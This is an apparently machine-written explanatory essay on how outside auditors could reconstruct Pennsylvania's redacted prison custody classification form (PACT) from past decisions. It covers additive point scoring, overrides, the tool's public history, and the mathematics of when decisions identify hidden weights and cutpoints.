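# Reconstructing a hidden risk-scoring rule from its decisions, and what this means for auditing redacted classification tools

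## What does it mean to reconstruct a hidden scoring rule?

Every person who enters a Pennsylvania state prison receives a custody level, a number from 1 to 5 that governs how closely staff supervise them. Level 1 is community corrections, 2 is minimum security, 3 medium, 4 close and 5 maximum. The number initially comes from a form, the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool (PACT). The Pennsylvania Department of Corrections' *Reception and Classification* (2011) makes it department policy to classify every prisoner this way. The form scores facts such as the person's offence and past record, but the department redacts the scoring details from its public documents.

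So a prisoner at level 4 knows the result and many of the facts behind it, but cannot check the arithmetic. Reconstruction is an attempt to get round this. An auditor (here, any outsider who examines a tool to hold its owner to account) collects many past cases, with the facts about each person and their level, and works out what rule could have produced those levels. Outside researchers did this for the Pennsylvania tool in 2021.

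Custody level decides which type of facility a person goes to and how much supervision they get there, according to Hardyman and Austin's (2021) *Objective Prison Classification*, a guide for US prison agencies. People in higher custody also have less access to education, counselling and vocational programmes, according to Beyer and Balster (2001) in *Assessment and Classification in Institutional Corrections*. The effect on parole is less direct. *Analyzing a Carceral Algorithm used by the Pennsylvania Department of Corrections* (2021) describes how the classification tool can affect a person's chances of further discipline and of finishing required programmes, which in turn affect variables in the state's parole algorithm. Custody level may also affect parole through visits, since visiting rights in Pennsylvania depend partly on it and *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification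 Tool* (2021) cites research linking visits to release on parole. That link is only a correlation, and prisoners who get visitors may differ from others in ways a parole board would notice anyway.

In a 2003 brief for the National Institute of Corrections, the Justice Department body that advises prison agencies, James Austin wrote that only California and the Federal Bureau of Prisons sorted prisoners by fixed criteria before 1980, but that virtually all 50 states did by 2003. The institute's own model, described in Gettinger's *Objective Classification* (1982), gives points to factors that research had tied to escape and violence, and the total sets the custody level. Beyer and Balster wrote that most methods in use were hybrids of this model and another, the Adult Internal Management System. An outsider can therefore make a decent first guess at the structure of a secret form, though a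 hybrid may not add up its points in quite the same way.

### From facts to a level

Massachusetts publishes the kind of detail that Pennsylvania withholds, so its form is a useful example. The Massachusetts Department of Correction's *Female Objective Point Base Classification Manual* (2025) lists five items that staff score when a woman is admitted.

| Item | Points for each answer |
|---|---|
| Severity of current offence | Low 1, moderate 3, high 5, highest 7 |
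| Most severe other conviction, last 4 years | None 0, low 1, moderate 3, high 5, highest 7 |
| Escapes and attempts | None 0. From non-secure custody: over a year ago 1, within the year 3. From secure custody, or with violence: over 10 years ago 1, 5 to 10 years ago 5, within 5 years 7 |
| Violence in custody, last 4 years | None 0, Category 2 incident 4, Category 1 incident (the gravest) 7 |
| Age | 38 or younger 0, 39 or older −2 |

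Ten points or more mean medium custody, and nine or fewer mean minimum. A woman of 30 whose current offence is in the highest band (7 points) and who has one Category 2 incident on her record (4 points) totals 11 and scores medium. A woman of 39 with the same record totals 9 and scores minimum.

An **additive scoring tool** is any form that works like this: it gives points for each fact about a person, adds them up and turns the total into a level. Each fact on the form is an *item*. The *weights* are the points that go with the possible answers, and the *cutpoints* are the totals at which one level ends and the next begins. In symbols,

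$$S = w_1(x_1) + w_2(x_2) + \dots + w_m(x_m), \qquad L = k \ \text{ when } \ c_k \le S < c_{k+1}$$

where $x_j$ is the person's answer on item $j$, $w_j(x_j)$ is the number of points for that answer, $S$ is the total, and $c_k$ is the lowest total that earns level $k$. The Massachusetts form has five items and a single cutpoint, at 10.

The result $L$ is the **scored level**. The **final level**, at which the person actually lives, can differ because staff may apply an override. An administrative override is one that law or policy requires. In Massachusetts, for instance, a woman with more than five years to her earliest release date cannot go to minimum custody, whatever her total score. A discretionary override is one that staff make on their own judgement, for reasons the form does not score, such as the notoriety of a crime.

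Hardyman and Austin give 5 to 15 percent of prisoners as the normal range for discretionary overrides, but actual rates can be much higher. *Development and Validation of the Nebraska Department of Correctional Services Prison Classification* (Hamilton and Kigerl, 2016) reports that roughly 40 percent of prisoners were not held at their scored level, though this figure also includes mandatory overrides, so the two are not quite comparable. In such a system, an auditor who has only the final levels sees the form's output heavily modified by other people's judgement.

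There is also usually more than one form. Massachusetts rescores women later in their sentence on eight items, with different points, and Pennsylvania reclassifies prisoners every year with a variant of its tool. The forms change over time. Hardyman, Austin and Tulloch (2002), in *Revalidating External Prison Classification Systems*, found many states reconsidering their items, weights, cutpoints and override factors. Massachusetts recently dropped education and employment from its initial form. Decisions made before and after a revision come from different rules, and an auditor who does not know the date of the change will try to fit one rule to both.

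### Running the rule backwards

The *forward problem* is to work out the decisions from the rule. Anyone with the Massachusetts manual and a woman's record can do this in a minute, and there is one right answer. The *inverse problem* is to work out the rule from the decisions, and many rules may fit the same decisions.

A risk level carries very little information. If the department released totals, each case would give the auditor an equation. A level gives only an inequality, because it shows only whether a woman's points reached the cutpoint. The Massachusetts form relies on twenty separate point values and a cutpoint, and the auditor has to work them all out from levels of "medium" or "minimum".

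Some of the leftover freedom in the weights and cutpoints is harmless. For example, doubling every weight and the cutpoint changes nobody's level, and neither does adding three points to every answer on one item and raising the cutpoint by three. Rules like these are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that their weights and cutpoints differ but they give the same level to everyone in the data. Collecting more records would not distinguish them.

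Other cases of equivalence do matter, because rules that fit the same records can classify a new person differently. Suppose that in some set of Massachusetts records every woman with a Category 1 incident also had a current offence in the high or highest band. The lowest total any of them could have is 7 + 5 − 2 = 10, so all of them score medium. An auditor who knows every other number on the form can infer that a Category 1 incident adds at least 7 points, but 12 or 50 would fit the records equally well. Another woman, with a Category 1 incident and a low-severity offence, has at most 8 points on the real form and scores minimum. On the auditor's 12-point version she has 13, or 11 if she is 39 or older, and scores medium.

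A quantity is **identifiable** if unlimited observable data could narrow it to one value. The weight in this example is not identifiable from those records, so a million more records of the same sort would leave it just as uncertain. The auditor needs more **coverage**, which is the range of answer combinations that actually occur. The Massachusetts form allows 720 combinations, and real prisoners will bunch in a few of them.

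Better coverage can settle the matter with only a few cases. Suppose the auditor wants to find the deduction for age and again knows the rest of the form. Two women, aged 38 and 39, each have 11 points from their other answers. The first scores medium and the second minimum, so the deduction must be at least 2. Two more women of the same ages have 12 points from their other answers and both score medium, so the deduction is at most 2. These four cases are enough, where the million were not, because they sit right at the cutpoint. There may be few people near a cutpoint, however. Of the nearly 14,000 people whose initial classification the Pennsylvania researchers could use, 51 were at level 5, so any evidence about the line between close and maximum custody comes from those 51 and the people just below them.

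### Records and test cases

How an auditor gets such cases depends on the kind of access they have. **Passive data** are records of past decisions, so the auditor has only the combinations that occurred in the prison population, as the Pennsylvania researchers did with the files they obtained from the department. **Query access** lets the auditor submit chosen test cases and see the tool's answers. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) follows earlier work in calling this black-box access, as opposed to white-box access, where the auditor sees the weights.

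For a prison form, query access would mean that the department scores invented files on request. The auditor could then submit files for the four women above, or submit all 720 combinations and learn the scored level for every possible record. Query access would not show when staff override that level, though, because they base a discretionary override on what they know or believe about a real prisoner.

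In machine learning, "inverse classification" usually means searching for an input that would get a wanted label from a known rule, rather than reconstructing the rule. *Inverse classification with logistic and softmax classifiers* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, 2026) distinguishes this from learning, which infers the rule from inputs and labels, and from prediction, which applies the rule to an input to get a label. For example, inverse classification could find the smallest change to a refused loan application that would get it approved. In the prison case, the equivalent question is what would have to be different for the 30-year-old with 11 points to score minimum.

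Reconstruction is much closer to what Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada call learning. But someone training a classifier will usually accept any rule that predicts well, while the auditor wants to recover one particular rule that already exists.

### What the auditor is after

How much of the rule an auditor needs to reconstruct depends on the audit's purpose. The weights, the decision rule and the disparities between groups are separate targets, and ample evidence for one can be useless for another.

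The decision rule maps answers to levels. To learn it, an auditor needs people's answers to the items and their scored levels, but not the individual points. The auditor who thinks a Category 1 incident is worth 50 points still predicts every level in those records correctly. That may be enough for a prisoner who wants to show that staff misapplied the form, as long as the data include people with the same answers.

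The weights matter when someone proposes changing the form. Massachusetts has twice raised the ceiling for minimum custody, from 6 points to 8 and later to 9. To predict whom the change from 8 to 9 would move, one must know who scores exactly 9 points, and a rule that only reproduces the old custody levels may get that wrong. Without a copy of the form, recovering the weights requires cases near the cutpoints that differ in only a few answers, and the assumption that the form adds up points for each answer.

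An auditor can measure the gap between Black and white prisoners in final custody level with only each person's race and final level, or a table of counts. Hardyman and colleagues reported no evident racial bias in Wisconsin's system because equal proportions of Black and white prisoners were assigned to each designation. Equal proportions show that there was no gap in final levels, but they are weak evidence that the system was unbiased. They would also appear if one group arrived with less serious records and the form or the staff raised its members to the same levels as the other group.

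Poor data can distort even a simple comparison between groups. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of two models, one that predicts reoffending and one that predicts healthcare coverage, and estimated how results differed between groups under several kinds of access. Using individual records altered by common privacy measures, such as anonymisation, could make the errors in these estimates much larger. Having the weights would not have helped. The Massachusetts manual lists every point value, but nobody can work out from it what share of Black women end up in medium custody, because that depends on the records of the people who arrive.

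The cause of a gap between groups is harder to establish than its size. The groups may differ in their answers on the items, perhaps because police or prison officers treated them differently earlier. The form may give many points to an item on which they differ. Or staff may override one group upwards more often than the other. An auditor needs the item answers, the scored level and the final level for the same people to tell these causes apart. If the file omits the scored level, a gap caused by staff overrides can look the same as one caused by the points.

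## What is publicly known about Pennsylvania's redacted tool?

Pennsylvania keeps the PACT's weights secret, but much about the tool is public through the department's manual, testimony to state legislators and studies for the National Institute of Corrections. These sources date from different years, and the form may have changed between them.

### The missing section of the manual

The Pennsylvania Department of Corrections publishes most of its procedures manual for reception and classification, but replaces Section 3, which covers the PACT, with a single page bearing the notice "This section is confidential and not for public dissemination." Under the department's rules, people outside it can get the confidential procedures only with approval from the Secretary of Corrections or someone the secretary designates. The redaction is therefore the department's own choice, and the secretary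 could lift it for all or part of the section. According to *Analysis of the Pennsylvania Additive Classification Tool*, the redaction is one reason so few people have analysed the tool.

The department left the table of contents unredacted. It shows that Section 3 is at least 54 pages long, with eight pages on initial classification, twelve on reclassification and ten on overrides. The attachments include a form for initial classification, another for reclassification, an override form, a guide to scoring the severity of current and prior offences, and a "Misconduct Conversion Table".

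The last two attachments matter to anyone trying to reconstruct the rule, because staff apparently convert each offence or disciplinary report to a severity before entering it on the form. According to the manual's glossary, every crime code has a gravity score based on how serious the public thinks the offence is. Counsellors who used the form in 1992 complained about having to translate severity scores into points. An auditor with a full list of someone's convictions would therefore still have to work out how the department groups offences and how many points each group gets.

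Families get much less information than this. PCAR's public guide, *What happens when a person is incarcerated in a state prison*, describes the PACT as a series of questions that staff use to set the custody level.

### Levels that the form does not decide

Other sections of the manual contain rules that fix or limit a person's level regardless of the form's total:

- Anyone whom staff identify as a "facility sexual predator" must be at level 4 or 5.
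- Anyone in a single cell because staff expect them to assault a cellmate must be at level 4 or above, although staff can recommend level 3 as an incentive for continued good conduct.
- Staff must move anyone they classify to boot camp down to level 2 if the person was at level 3 or 4.
- New arrivals whom staff have not yet classified are at level 4.
- Parole violators with a pending case are generally at level 3.

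An auditor who doesn't know these rules will misread some of the data. For example, a man with a short sentence and no record may appear at level 4 for his first weeks in prison because nobody has scored him yet. An auditor who treats that level as the form's output will look for points he never had.

The form may not produce levels 1 and 5. Harrison (2000), then the department's chief of classification services, told legislators in *Testimony before the House Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Corrections* that the tool recommends level 2, 3 or 4. Staff assigned level 1 for reasons such as approval to live in a community corrections centre, and level 5 because of disciplinary problems. According to the manual's glossary, level 5 can also be for people who need protection from other prisoners.

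If this was still the practice in the years covered by the 2021 reconstructions, there is no cutpoint between close and maximum custody to recover, and the 51 people at level 5 were not placed there by their points. Hardyman, Austin and Peyton (2004), in *Prisoner Intake Systems*, describe the PACT as sorting prisoners into five levels, but they may mean the whole process, including staff decisions as well as the score.

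The manual also requires a prisoner serving life who wants an outside work assignment to have a total score, or "PACT raw score", in the range for level 2. So each level corresponds to a range of totals, and staff can look at the total separately from the level at which the person lives.

### What the form scores

Before the PACT, Pennsylvania used a scoring system developed by a company called Correctional Services Group. In 1991 the department decided to replace it with one based on the National Institute of Corrections' additive model. Sources give different dates for the PACT because they date different steps. Hardyman, Austin and Peyton put its development in 1991. Evaluators funded by the institute, who visited Pennsylvania in December 1992, dated its introduction to the spring of that year, but elsewhere in their report they wrote that it had been in effect for only two months when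 they visited. By then staff had scored about 4,300 of some 25,000 prisoners, so the department may have introduced it gradually.

According to Harrison, a multidisciplinary committee picked factors that looked likely to predict misconduct, and also considered what the public thought important. It tried draft forms on a sample of prisoners, compared the results with their misconduct records and kept the more predictive factors. The evaluators, who were more sceptical about the forms in both states, wrote that the severity of the current offence and the time left to serve contributed heavily to custody level but had little or no relationship to misconduct. The departments included these factors because their policy was to start people with violent offences or long sentences in high security.

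If the decisions leave the weight for offence severity uncertain, an auditor who estimated it from Pennsylvania's misconduct records would therefore probably get too low a value. That method assumes the designers weighted each item by how well it predicts misconduct.

The tool's items are public. Harrison listed them for the legislators in 2000, and the list in Hardyman and colleagues from 2004 matches, except that it combines age, marital status and employment into one "stability" item. The item numbers in the 1992 evaluation fit both lists. Only a few point values are public, all from that evaluation.

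| Item | Initial form | Yearly form | Points known from 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of current offence | Yes | Yes | None |
| Severity of criminal history | Yes | Yes | None |
| Escape history | Yes | Yes | None |
| Age | Yes | Yes | None |
| Behaviour in earlier custody | Yes | No | "Satisfactory" and "marginal" are 4 points apart |
| Number of prior commitments | Yes | No | None |
| Time to expected release | Yes | No | None |
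| Marital status | Yes | No | None |
| Employment | Yes | No | None |
| History of violence in prison | No | Yes | See the note on assaults below |
| Number of disciplinary reports | No | Yes | See the note on assaults below |
| Most severe report in past 18 months | No | Yes | See the note on assaults below |
| Programme participation | No | Yes | −3 for completing an agreed programme |
| Work performance | No | Yes | None |
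| Housing performance | No | Yes | None |

Staff told the evaluators that an assault added 10 or 11 points when they rescored a prisoner. The evaluators did not break these points down by item, and one assault could count toward all three disciplinary items.

### The score ranges

The evaluation also printed the range of totals for each custody level: 1 to 13 for minimum, 14 to 22 for medium and 24 to 49 for close. The omission of 23 is probably a misprint, but it is unclear from the text whether 23 should count as medium or close.

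If these ranges still apply, they are very useful to an auditor because they fix the scale of the weights. With cutpoints at 14 and at 23 or 24, a weight of four means four of the department's own points.

Under these ranges, a single judgement can also change a person's classification. For someone whose total is between 10 and 13 with a "satisfactory" record in earlier custody, a counsellor marking the record "marginal" instead would raise the total by four and move the person from minimum to medium.

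It is less clear whether the ranges apply to the yearly form. If they do, an assault would move anyone who otherwise scored medium into close custody, because medium starts at 14 points, an assault adds at least 10, and close starts at 24. But someone who otherwise scored minimum would reach 24 only with 13 points before an 11-point assault, and would usually end up in medium. Staff described a stronger effect, saying that an assault almost automatically led to maximum custody, by which the evaluators seem to mean level 4. In the evaluators' case studies, all six minimum-custody prisoners with serious misconducts had moved to maximum, with no overrides. The yearly form may have had lower cutpoints, or these six may have had other points that the evaluators did not report, but the evidence is too limited to tell which.

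Harrison testified that the department designed the forms to put 37 percent of prisoners at level 2, 39 percent at level 3 and 17 percent at level 4, and compared the actual shares with these targets every month. Hardyman and colleagues reported similar figures at intake, with 40 percent in minimum, 38 in medium and 17 in close custody. An auditor who had everyone's total scores could use these shares to make a fair guess at the cutpoints. The department's early policy statement said that the PACT was to drive "heads, beds and budgets", so the cutpoints may partly reflect how many beds of each type there were.

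### How consistently counsellors filled it in

The evaluators tested whether different counsellors would score the same person the same way. At the Camp Hill reception centre, four counsellors each scored the same four files on the initial form, for a total of 16 scorings. At two other prisons, counsellors did 28 scorings on the yearly form. For each item, the evaluators reported the percentage of scorings without a disagreement.

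On the initial form, counsellors agreed least on behaviour in earlier custody, at 63 percent. Six of the 16 scorings of this item counted as disagreements, three of them on the same file. Agreement was 81 percent on the number of prior commitments and 100 percent on escape history. On the yearly form, agreement was lowest on work performance, at 68 percent, and housing performance, at 71 percent. Counsellors still agreed on the final level in all 44 scorings.

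The evaluators attributed this to the width of the ranges, since a person's total can move several points without crossing a cutpoint. That is reassuring for prisoners in the middle of a range. But a four-point disagreement matters most for people close to a cutpoint, and a dozen or so files are unlikely to include many of them. The perfect score is therefore weak evidence about the cases where an inconsistent answer would change someone's custody.

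Some of the disagreement came from the instructions. Counsellors disagreed about whether the item on earlier custody included behaviour in the county jail just before prison, and information from the jails was often missing. On the yearly form, some counsellors never gave the −3 for drug or alcohol counselling because they believed such counselling is never complete. Marital status and employment generally came from the prisoner's own account. Criminal history did too when neither a pre-sentence report nor an official arrest record was available.

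If the department's file contains the answers counsellors entered on each item, the points rule should still reproduce the scored level exactly, even where an answer was wrong. But if an auditor has to work out the answers from court records or dates, these inconsistencies will look like exceptions to the rule, and no choice of weights will fit everyone.

The records were also incomplete because some staff thought the points for assault were too high and avoided giving them by not rescoring every prisoner who had committed an assault. The evaluators remarked that this either subverted the system or saved it, depending on one's point of view. For an auditor, this means the yearly scores may leave out many assaults, and the ones they include are those staff thought serious enough to score.

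Prisoners knew little about the form. Of the 18 whom the evaluators interviewed in Pennsylvania, 10 knew their classification, and only one mentioned criminal record as a reason for it. The evaluators recommended showing prisoners their PACT results, because people who understand how their behaviour affects their level have more reason to behave well. The department's description of the tool as "behavior driven" seems to support this. The argument for secrecy is that prisoners might game a form they understood.

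### Overrides on paper and in practice

The manual's detailed rules on overrides are confidential, but its glossary defines both kinds in the usual way. Administrative overrides are mandatory, and the others are based on factors that the form does not consider. An administrative override takes effect as soon as staff enter it.

Hardyman and colleagues list escape history and the nature of the current offence among the grounds for discretionary overrides, although the form already scores escape history and offence severity. The same escape could therefore add to someone's points and also be the reason for raising their level. The label "administrative" is also unreliable. A prisoner serving life needs an administrative override to get an outside assignment, but staff review each case on its merits and the Secretary of Corrections makes the final decision. This is in effect a discretionary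 override, so an auditor who sorted overrides by their official label would misclassify it.

The reported override rates are hard to compare. Harrison reported a rate of 7 percent in 2000, within the 5 to 15 percent that the department expected, and said that the central office had to approve each override. The 1992 scoring exercise produced 11 overrides in 44 scorings, or 25 percent, but most were automatic, and several counsellors scored each file, so one prisoner could account for three or four overrides. In the case studies, the evaluators found no overrides in 43 decisions. Counsellors told the evaluators that they rarely used their own judgement to change a level and were unsure when they should.

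In two of the exercise's 44 scorings, counsellors put the prisoner at the correct level but did not record the override that level required. If this happened in ordinary work, the department's file would show the level as if it had come from the points, and the error would be hard to spot from outside. An auditor who removed every recorded override would still be left with some overridden cases.

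### Later versions, and whether the PACT is still in use

The department has changed the tool since 1992. In 1997 it found that the PACT was placing women in higher custody than necessary because their misconduct rates differed from what the designers had expected, and it adjusted the tool. Harrison did not explain whether the adjustment changed the weights, the cutpoints or something else. The safest course for an auditor is to fit separate models for men and women, at least for decisions after 1997. Hardyman and colleagues later reported that a new validation study had found the system sound but that minor adjustments might improve its predictions. Whether the department made them is not public.

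The department issued the current policy in January 2011 to replace one from 2003, and has revised individual sections since. Most other sections carry dates of issue, the latest in August 2017, but the notice in place of Section 3 is undated. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the manual when the scoring last changed, or whether the 1992 score ranges survived any of these revisions.

It is unclear whether Pennsylvania still uses the PACT. According to a student research poster, another tool, the STRONG-R (Static Risk and Offender Needs Guide, Revised), replaced it in 2022. A copy of the manual stored in June 2025 still lists the PACT as the tool that sets custody levels, but this is weak evidence that staff still use it, since the copy has no visible revision after 2017 and the department may not have updated the text. The poster may also be wrong about what changed. The STRONG-R's name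 suggests that it deals with risk and programme needs, so the department could have adopted it for those purposes and kept the PACT for custody. A department notice announcing the change, or a custody form that staff completed after 2022, would answer the question.

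## When do decisions determine the hidden rule?

Inconsistent scoring and unrecorded overrides would make Pennsylvania's records hard for an auditor to use. To see how much decisions can reveal under ideal conditions, suppose that staff never override the form, that the form never changes, and that the auditor has the scored level and every answer exactly as staff entered it. Cleaner records cannot reveal anything that stays hidden under these conditions.

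A **profile** is a complete set of answers. Under ideal conditions, everyone with the same profile gets the same level, so the auditor knows the level of every profile that occurs, even if it occurs only once. It is harder to determine what level an unseen profile would get and how many points each answer is worth.

### Changes that no decision can reveal

The harmless changes, such as doubling every number or shifting one item's points along with the cutpoint, follow one pattern. An auditor can multiply all the weights by any positive number $a$, add any number $b_j$ to all the answers on item $j$, and adjust the cutpoints:

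$$w_j'(x_j) = a\,w_j(x_j) + b_j, \qquad c_k' = a\,c_k + b_1 + \dots + b_m$$

A person's total $S$ becomes $aS + b_1 + \dots + b_m$. Each cutpoint changes in the same way, so a total that reached a cutpoint before still reaches it.

The usual remedy is to give the lowest-scoring answer on each item 0 points and set one weight to 1, by convention. Horowitz and Lee (2025) fix the first coefficient of their model this way in *Binary Classification with the Maximum Score Model and Linear Programming*. On the Massachusetts form, five zeros and one fixed weight leave 15 of the 21 numbers to be determined from the data. Setting only the zeros leaves the form's decisions unchanged. The offence item then scores 0, 2, 4 and 6 instead of 1, 3, 5 and 7, being 38 or younger adds 2 points where being older used to subtract 2, and the cutpoint rises from 10 to 11.

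Without a shared convention, two auditors could report 2 points and 10 points for the same answer and still have found the same rule.

### Three items and one cutpoint

Some ambiguities remain after any such convention, even in very small forms. For example, a form might have three yes/no items, where a violent current offence adds 4 points, a prior prison term adds 3, being under 25 adds 2, and a "no" adds nothing. The table shows the levels of the eight possible profiles under three choices of cutpoint.

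| Items with a "yes" | Total | Cutpoint 5 | Cutpoint 6 | Cutpoints 5 and 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Low | Low | Low |
| Under 25 | 2 | Low | Low | Low |
| Prior term | 3 | Low | Low | Low |
| Violent offence | 4 | Low | Low | Low |
| Prior term, under 25 | 5 | High | Low | Middle |
| Violent offence, under 25 | 6 | High | High | Middle |
| Violent offence, prior term | 7 | High | High | High |
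| All three | 9 | High | High | High |

With the cutpoint at 5, anyone with two or more of the three facts scores high. A form that gives 1 point for each fact, with a cutpoint of 2, classifies everyone the same way. Even with a million people in every profile, an auditor could not tell from the data whether the form gives 4, 3 and 2 points or 1 point for each fact.

Any other three positive weights would also fit the decisions, with a suitable cutpoint, as long as the largest is smaller than the other two combined. For example, weights of 100, 100 and 1 fit with a cutpoint of 101, and so do weights of 1, 100 and 100. If the auditor fixes the violent offence at 1 point, the weight for being under 25 could be any positive number. So an auditor who fitted the 1-1-1 form would have no evidence for reporting that youth counts as much as violence.

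The difference appears when someone changes the form. If the department raises its cutpoint from 5 to 6, only people under 25 with a prior term and a non-violent offence move down. An auditor who believes the form is 1-1-1 would model a stricter rule by raising the cutpoint from 2 to 3, and predict that everyone with exactly two of the facts moves down.

Few people under 25 have already served a prison term, so the file may contain nobody with that profile. The auditor then cannot tell a cutpoint of 5, where any two facts are enough for a high score, from a cutpoint of 6, where nobody scores high without a violent offence.

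Adding a third level, with a second cutpoint at 7, helps only partly. The person with a violent offence and a prior term now gets a higher level than people with either of the other two pairs. Replacing either item with youth lowers the level, so youth must be worth the least. But youth gives the middle level when combined with either the violent offence or the prior term, so the auditor still can't rank violence against prior terms. Weights of 3, 4 and 2 give the same levels for all eight profiles. Only a cutpoint at 4 or at 6 would separate the two items.

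Outside knowledge can narrow the possible weights more than extra decisions can here. If the auditor learns that the points are whole numbers, that a "no" scores 0 and that the cutpoint is 5, the infinite range of possible weights shrinks to 23 sets. If the auditor also knows about the cutpoint at 7, only four remain: 4-3-2, 3-4-2, 4-4-2 and 4-4-1. Pennsylvania's 1992 score ranges would similarly reduce the possibilities, if they still apply.

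### How many rules there are, and how many profiles settle one

Infinitely many weights are possible, but they produce a finite number of rules. Anthony (2026), in *Chamber geometry and specification numbers of Boolean threshold functions*, lists how many different rules a form with yes/no items and one cutpoint can produce: 14 for two items, 104 for three, 1,882 for four and 94,572 for five. For nine items there are about 144 quadrillion. These counts allow a "yes" to subtract points. If a "yes" can only add points, three items give 20 rules, and the auditor of the small form above is choosing among those.

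For long forms, *Singularity of {±1}-matrices* supplies a formula. With $m$ items, as *Singularity of {±1}-matrices and asymptotics of the number of threshold functions* (2020) proves, the number of rules approaches

$$2\binom{2^m-1}{m}$$

as $m$ grows. At nine items the formula is still about 85 times too high, so it is a guide to the growth and not much use for counting the rules of a real form.

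Each yes/no decision can at best halve the number of candidate rules. Even an auditor who could choose which profiles to test would therefore need at least 58 of the 512 possible ones to identify some of the nine-item rules.

Confirming a rule takes fewer profiles than finding it. Anthony studies the smallest set of profiles whose risk levels are consistent with only one rule. For $m$ items, this set has at least $m+1$ profiles and, on average, at most $2m$. The average for nine items is 13.9. These numbers are small because they assume that the auditor already has the right profiles, which depend on the rule.

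A profile belongs to this smallest set if changing its level alone gives another rule that some weights could produce. On the 4-3-2 form with the cutpoint at 5, the set contains the three profiles with one "yes" and the three with two. If any one of these six is missing from the data, two rules fit the rest. The levels of the other two profiles follow from these six, so the auditor doesn't need cases of them.

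With the cutpoint at 6, four profiles are enough: the violent offence alone and the three pairs. Moving the cutpoint by one point reduces the number of profiles the auditor needs by a third, from six to four, which nobody could have predicted without already knowing the form.

Simple rules can be the hardest to confirm, because an auditor who wants to show that an item never matters has to check the profiles where it might. If a form has two items and only one affects the result, the auditor needs the decisions for all four profiles. If a nine-item form puts everybody at the low level, the auditor needs all 512, because for each profile, some set of weights would put only that profile above the low level.

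An auditor who looks for the smallest whole-number weights that reproduce the decisions may find more than one set. The same problem arises in weighted voting, where parties or shareholders have different numbers of votes and a motion needs a certain total to pass. *On minimum integer representations of weighted games* (2011) reports that a smallest set of whole-number weights always exists for fewer than eight voters. For eight voters, *On minimum sum representations for weighted voting games* (Kurz, 2011) reports 154 voting rules with two different sets of weights that tie for the smallest sum. Pennsylvania's initial form has nine items, most of them probably with more than two answers.

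Even when the smallest set of numbers is unique, it may not be the real one. For the small form, the smallest set is 1-1-1, but the department's form uses 4-3-2. A committee that weighs misconduct records against public opinion has no particular reason to end up with the smallest numbers that produce the same decisions.

### Chow's theorem

Sometimes an auditor has only tables, not individual records. C.-K. Chow proved in 1961 that tables can be enough to determine the rule for a form with yes/no items and one cutpoint. The counts must include every possible profile once: how many profiles score high and, for each item, how many of those high-scoring profiles have a "yes" on it. For the 4-3-2 form with the cutpoint at 5, four profiles score high, and each item has a "yes" in three of them. By Chow's theorem, no other rule, additive or not, has the same counts.

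De, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2012), in *Nearly optimal solutions for the Chow Parameters Problem*, give a proof that takes only a few lines. They use averages, with +1 for "yes" and −1 for "no", but counts contain the same information. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if the form puts profile $x$ at the high level and 0 if not, and let $G$ be another rule with the same counts. Lower the cutpoint $c$ by a hair, so that no total falls exactly on it. The total $S(x)$ is a weighted sum of the answers, so equal counts imply

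$$\sum_x \big(S(x)-c\big)\big(F(x)-G(x)\big) = 0$$

On any profile where the two rules disagree, $S(x)-c$ and $F(x)-G(x)$ are both positive if $F$ is high and $G$ is low, and both negative if $F$ is low and $G$ is high. Their product is therefore positive. A sum of positive numbers can't be zero, so there are no such profiles, and $F$ and $G$ are the same rule.

The proof requires the rule to be additive. For example, a rule might score people high if they have exactly one of two facts. Two profiles then score high, and each fact appears in one of them. The opposite rule, which scores people high if they have both facts or neither, gives the same counts.

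The theorem also concerns decisions, not points. The 4-3-2 and 1-1-1 forms make the same decisions and therefore have the same counts, so the counts cannot distinguish between them.

Real tables count people, and some profiles are much more common than others. The proof still works if the sum runs over people instead of profiles. So if a department with an additive form published how many people at each level had each answer, only one assignment of levels to the profiles that occur could match the tables. To find that assignment, the auditor would still need to know how many people had each profile. The tables would not directly determine the levels of profiles that nobody has.

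If a table is missing some of Chow's averages, more than one rule may match the rest. *Reconstructing weighted voting schemes from partial information about their power indices* (2020) studies the problem of finding a rule that does. For example, if an auditor of the small form knows only that four of the eight profiles score high and that two of those four are under 25, the high level could go to everyone with a violent offence or to everyone with a prior term.

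Rounded or estimated averages are another problem. De and colleagues prove that a rule whose averages are close to the true ones must make mostly the same decisions, but this agreement improves slowly as the averages get closer.

### Inputs that vary continuously

There are conditions under which decisions do reveal the weights. The best known come from econometrics, where researchers try to infer what people value from their yes/no choices, and the economist Charles Manski set them out in 1985. Komarova (2009), in *Binary Choice Models with Discrete Regressors*, restates them for a model that looks a lot like a scoring form:

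$$Y = 1 \ \text{ when } \ \beta_1 X_1 + \dots + \beta_k X_k + U \ge 0, \quad \text{otherwise } Y = 0$$

For a prison form, $Y=1$ would mean the high level, and the $X$s would be the answers. One $X$ is a constant that serves as the cutpoint. The $\beta$s are the weights, and $U$ is everything else that affected the decision, such as a counsellor's hunch.

Manski assumes that $U$ has median zero among people with the same answers, so hunches push people up as often as down. Then at least half the people with a given profile score high if and only if the profile's weighted total is zero or more, so the majority decision shows which side of the cutpoint the profile is on. The restriction allows hunches to be stronger for some profiles than for others. Under ideal conditions there are no hunches, so it holds automatically. Overrides that consistently push one kind of person up would violate it.

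The other conditions are that no input is an exact combination of the others, and that at least one input that affects the decision varies continuously over the whole range of numbers, whatever a person's other answers are. If all the conditions hold, unlimited data determine every weight, apart from the choice of scale.

A continuous input helps so much because the auditor can measure the other weights against it. Suppose a form gives one point for each year left to serve, counted to the day. If the level changes at 10 years for people with no other points and at 7.3 years for people whose only other points come from a violent offence, the violent offence must be worth 2.7 points. The auditor can find the weight of every other answer in the same way.

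The range has to be wide enough to include the point where the level changes. If a violent offence were worth 12 points, the level would change at minus 2 years to serve, which is impossible. Everyone with a violent offence would score high, so the auditor could conclude only that the offence is worth at least 10 points.

Strictly speaking, no audit meets this condition, because a file of finitely many people contains finitely many values, as Rosen and Ura (2023) point out in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand*. This hardly matters when there are thousands of different release dates, but it matters a great deal when there are only five possible answers.

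### Forms with only a few answers

Points-based forms tend to sort continuous variables, such as age and time to expected release (both on Pennsylvania's initial form), into bands before scoring them. On the Massachusetts form, a woman gets the same points for age at 20 as at 38, and 2 fewer at 39. An auditor with exact birth dates could find where a band begins, but could not measure the points by varying age within a band, because the points stay the same there.

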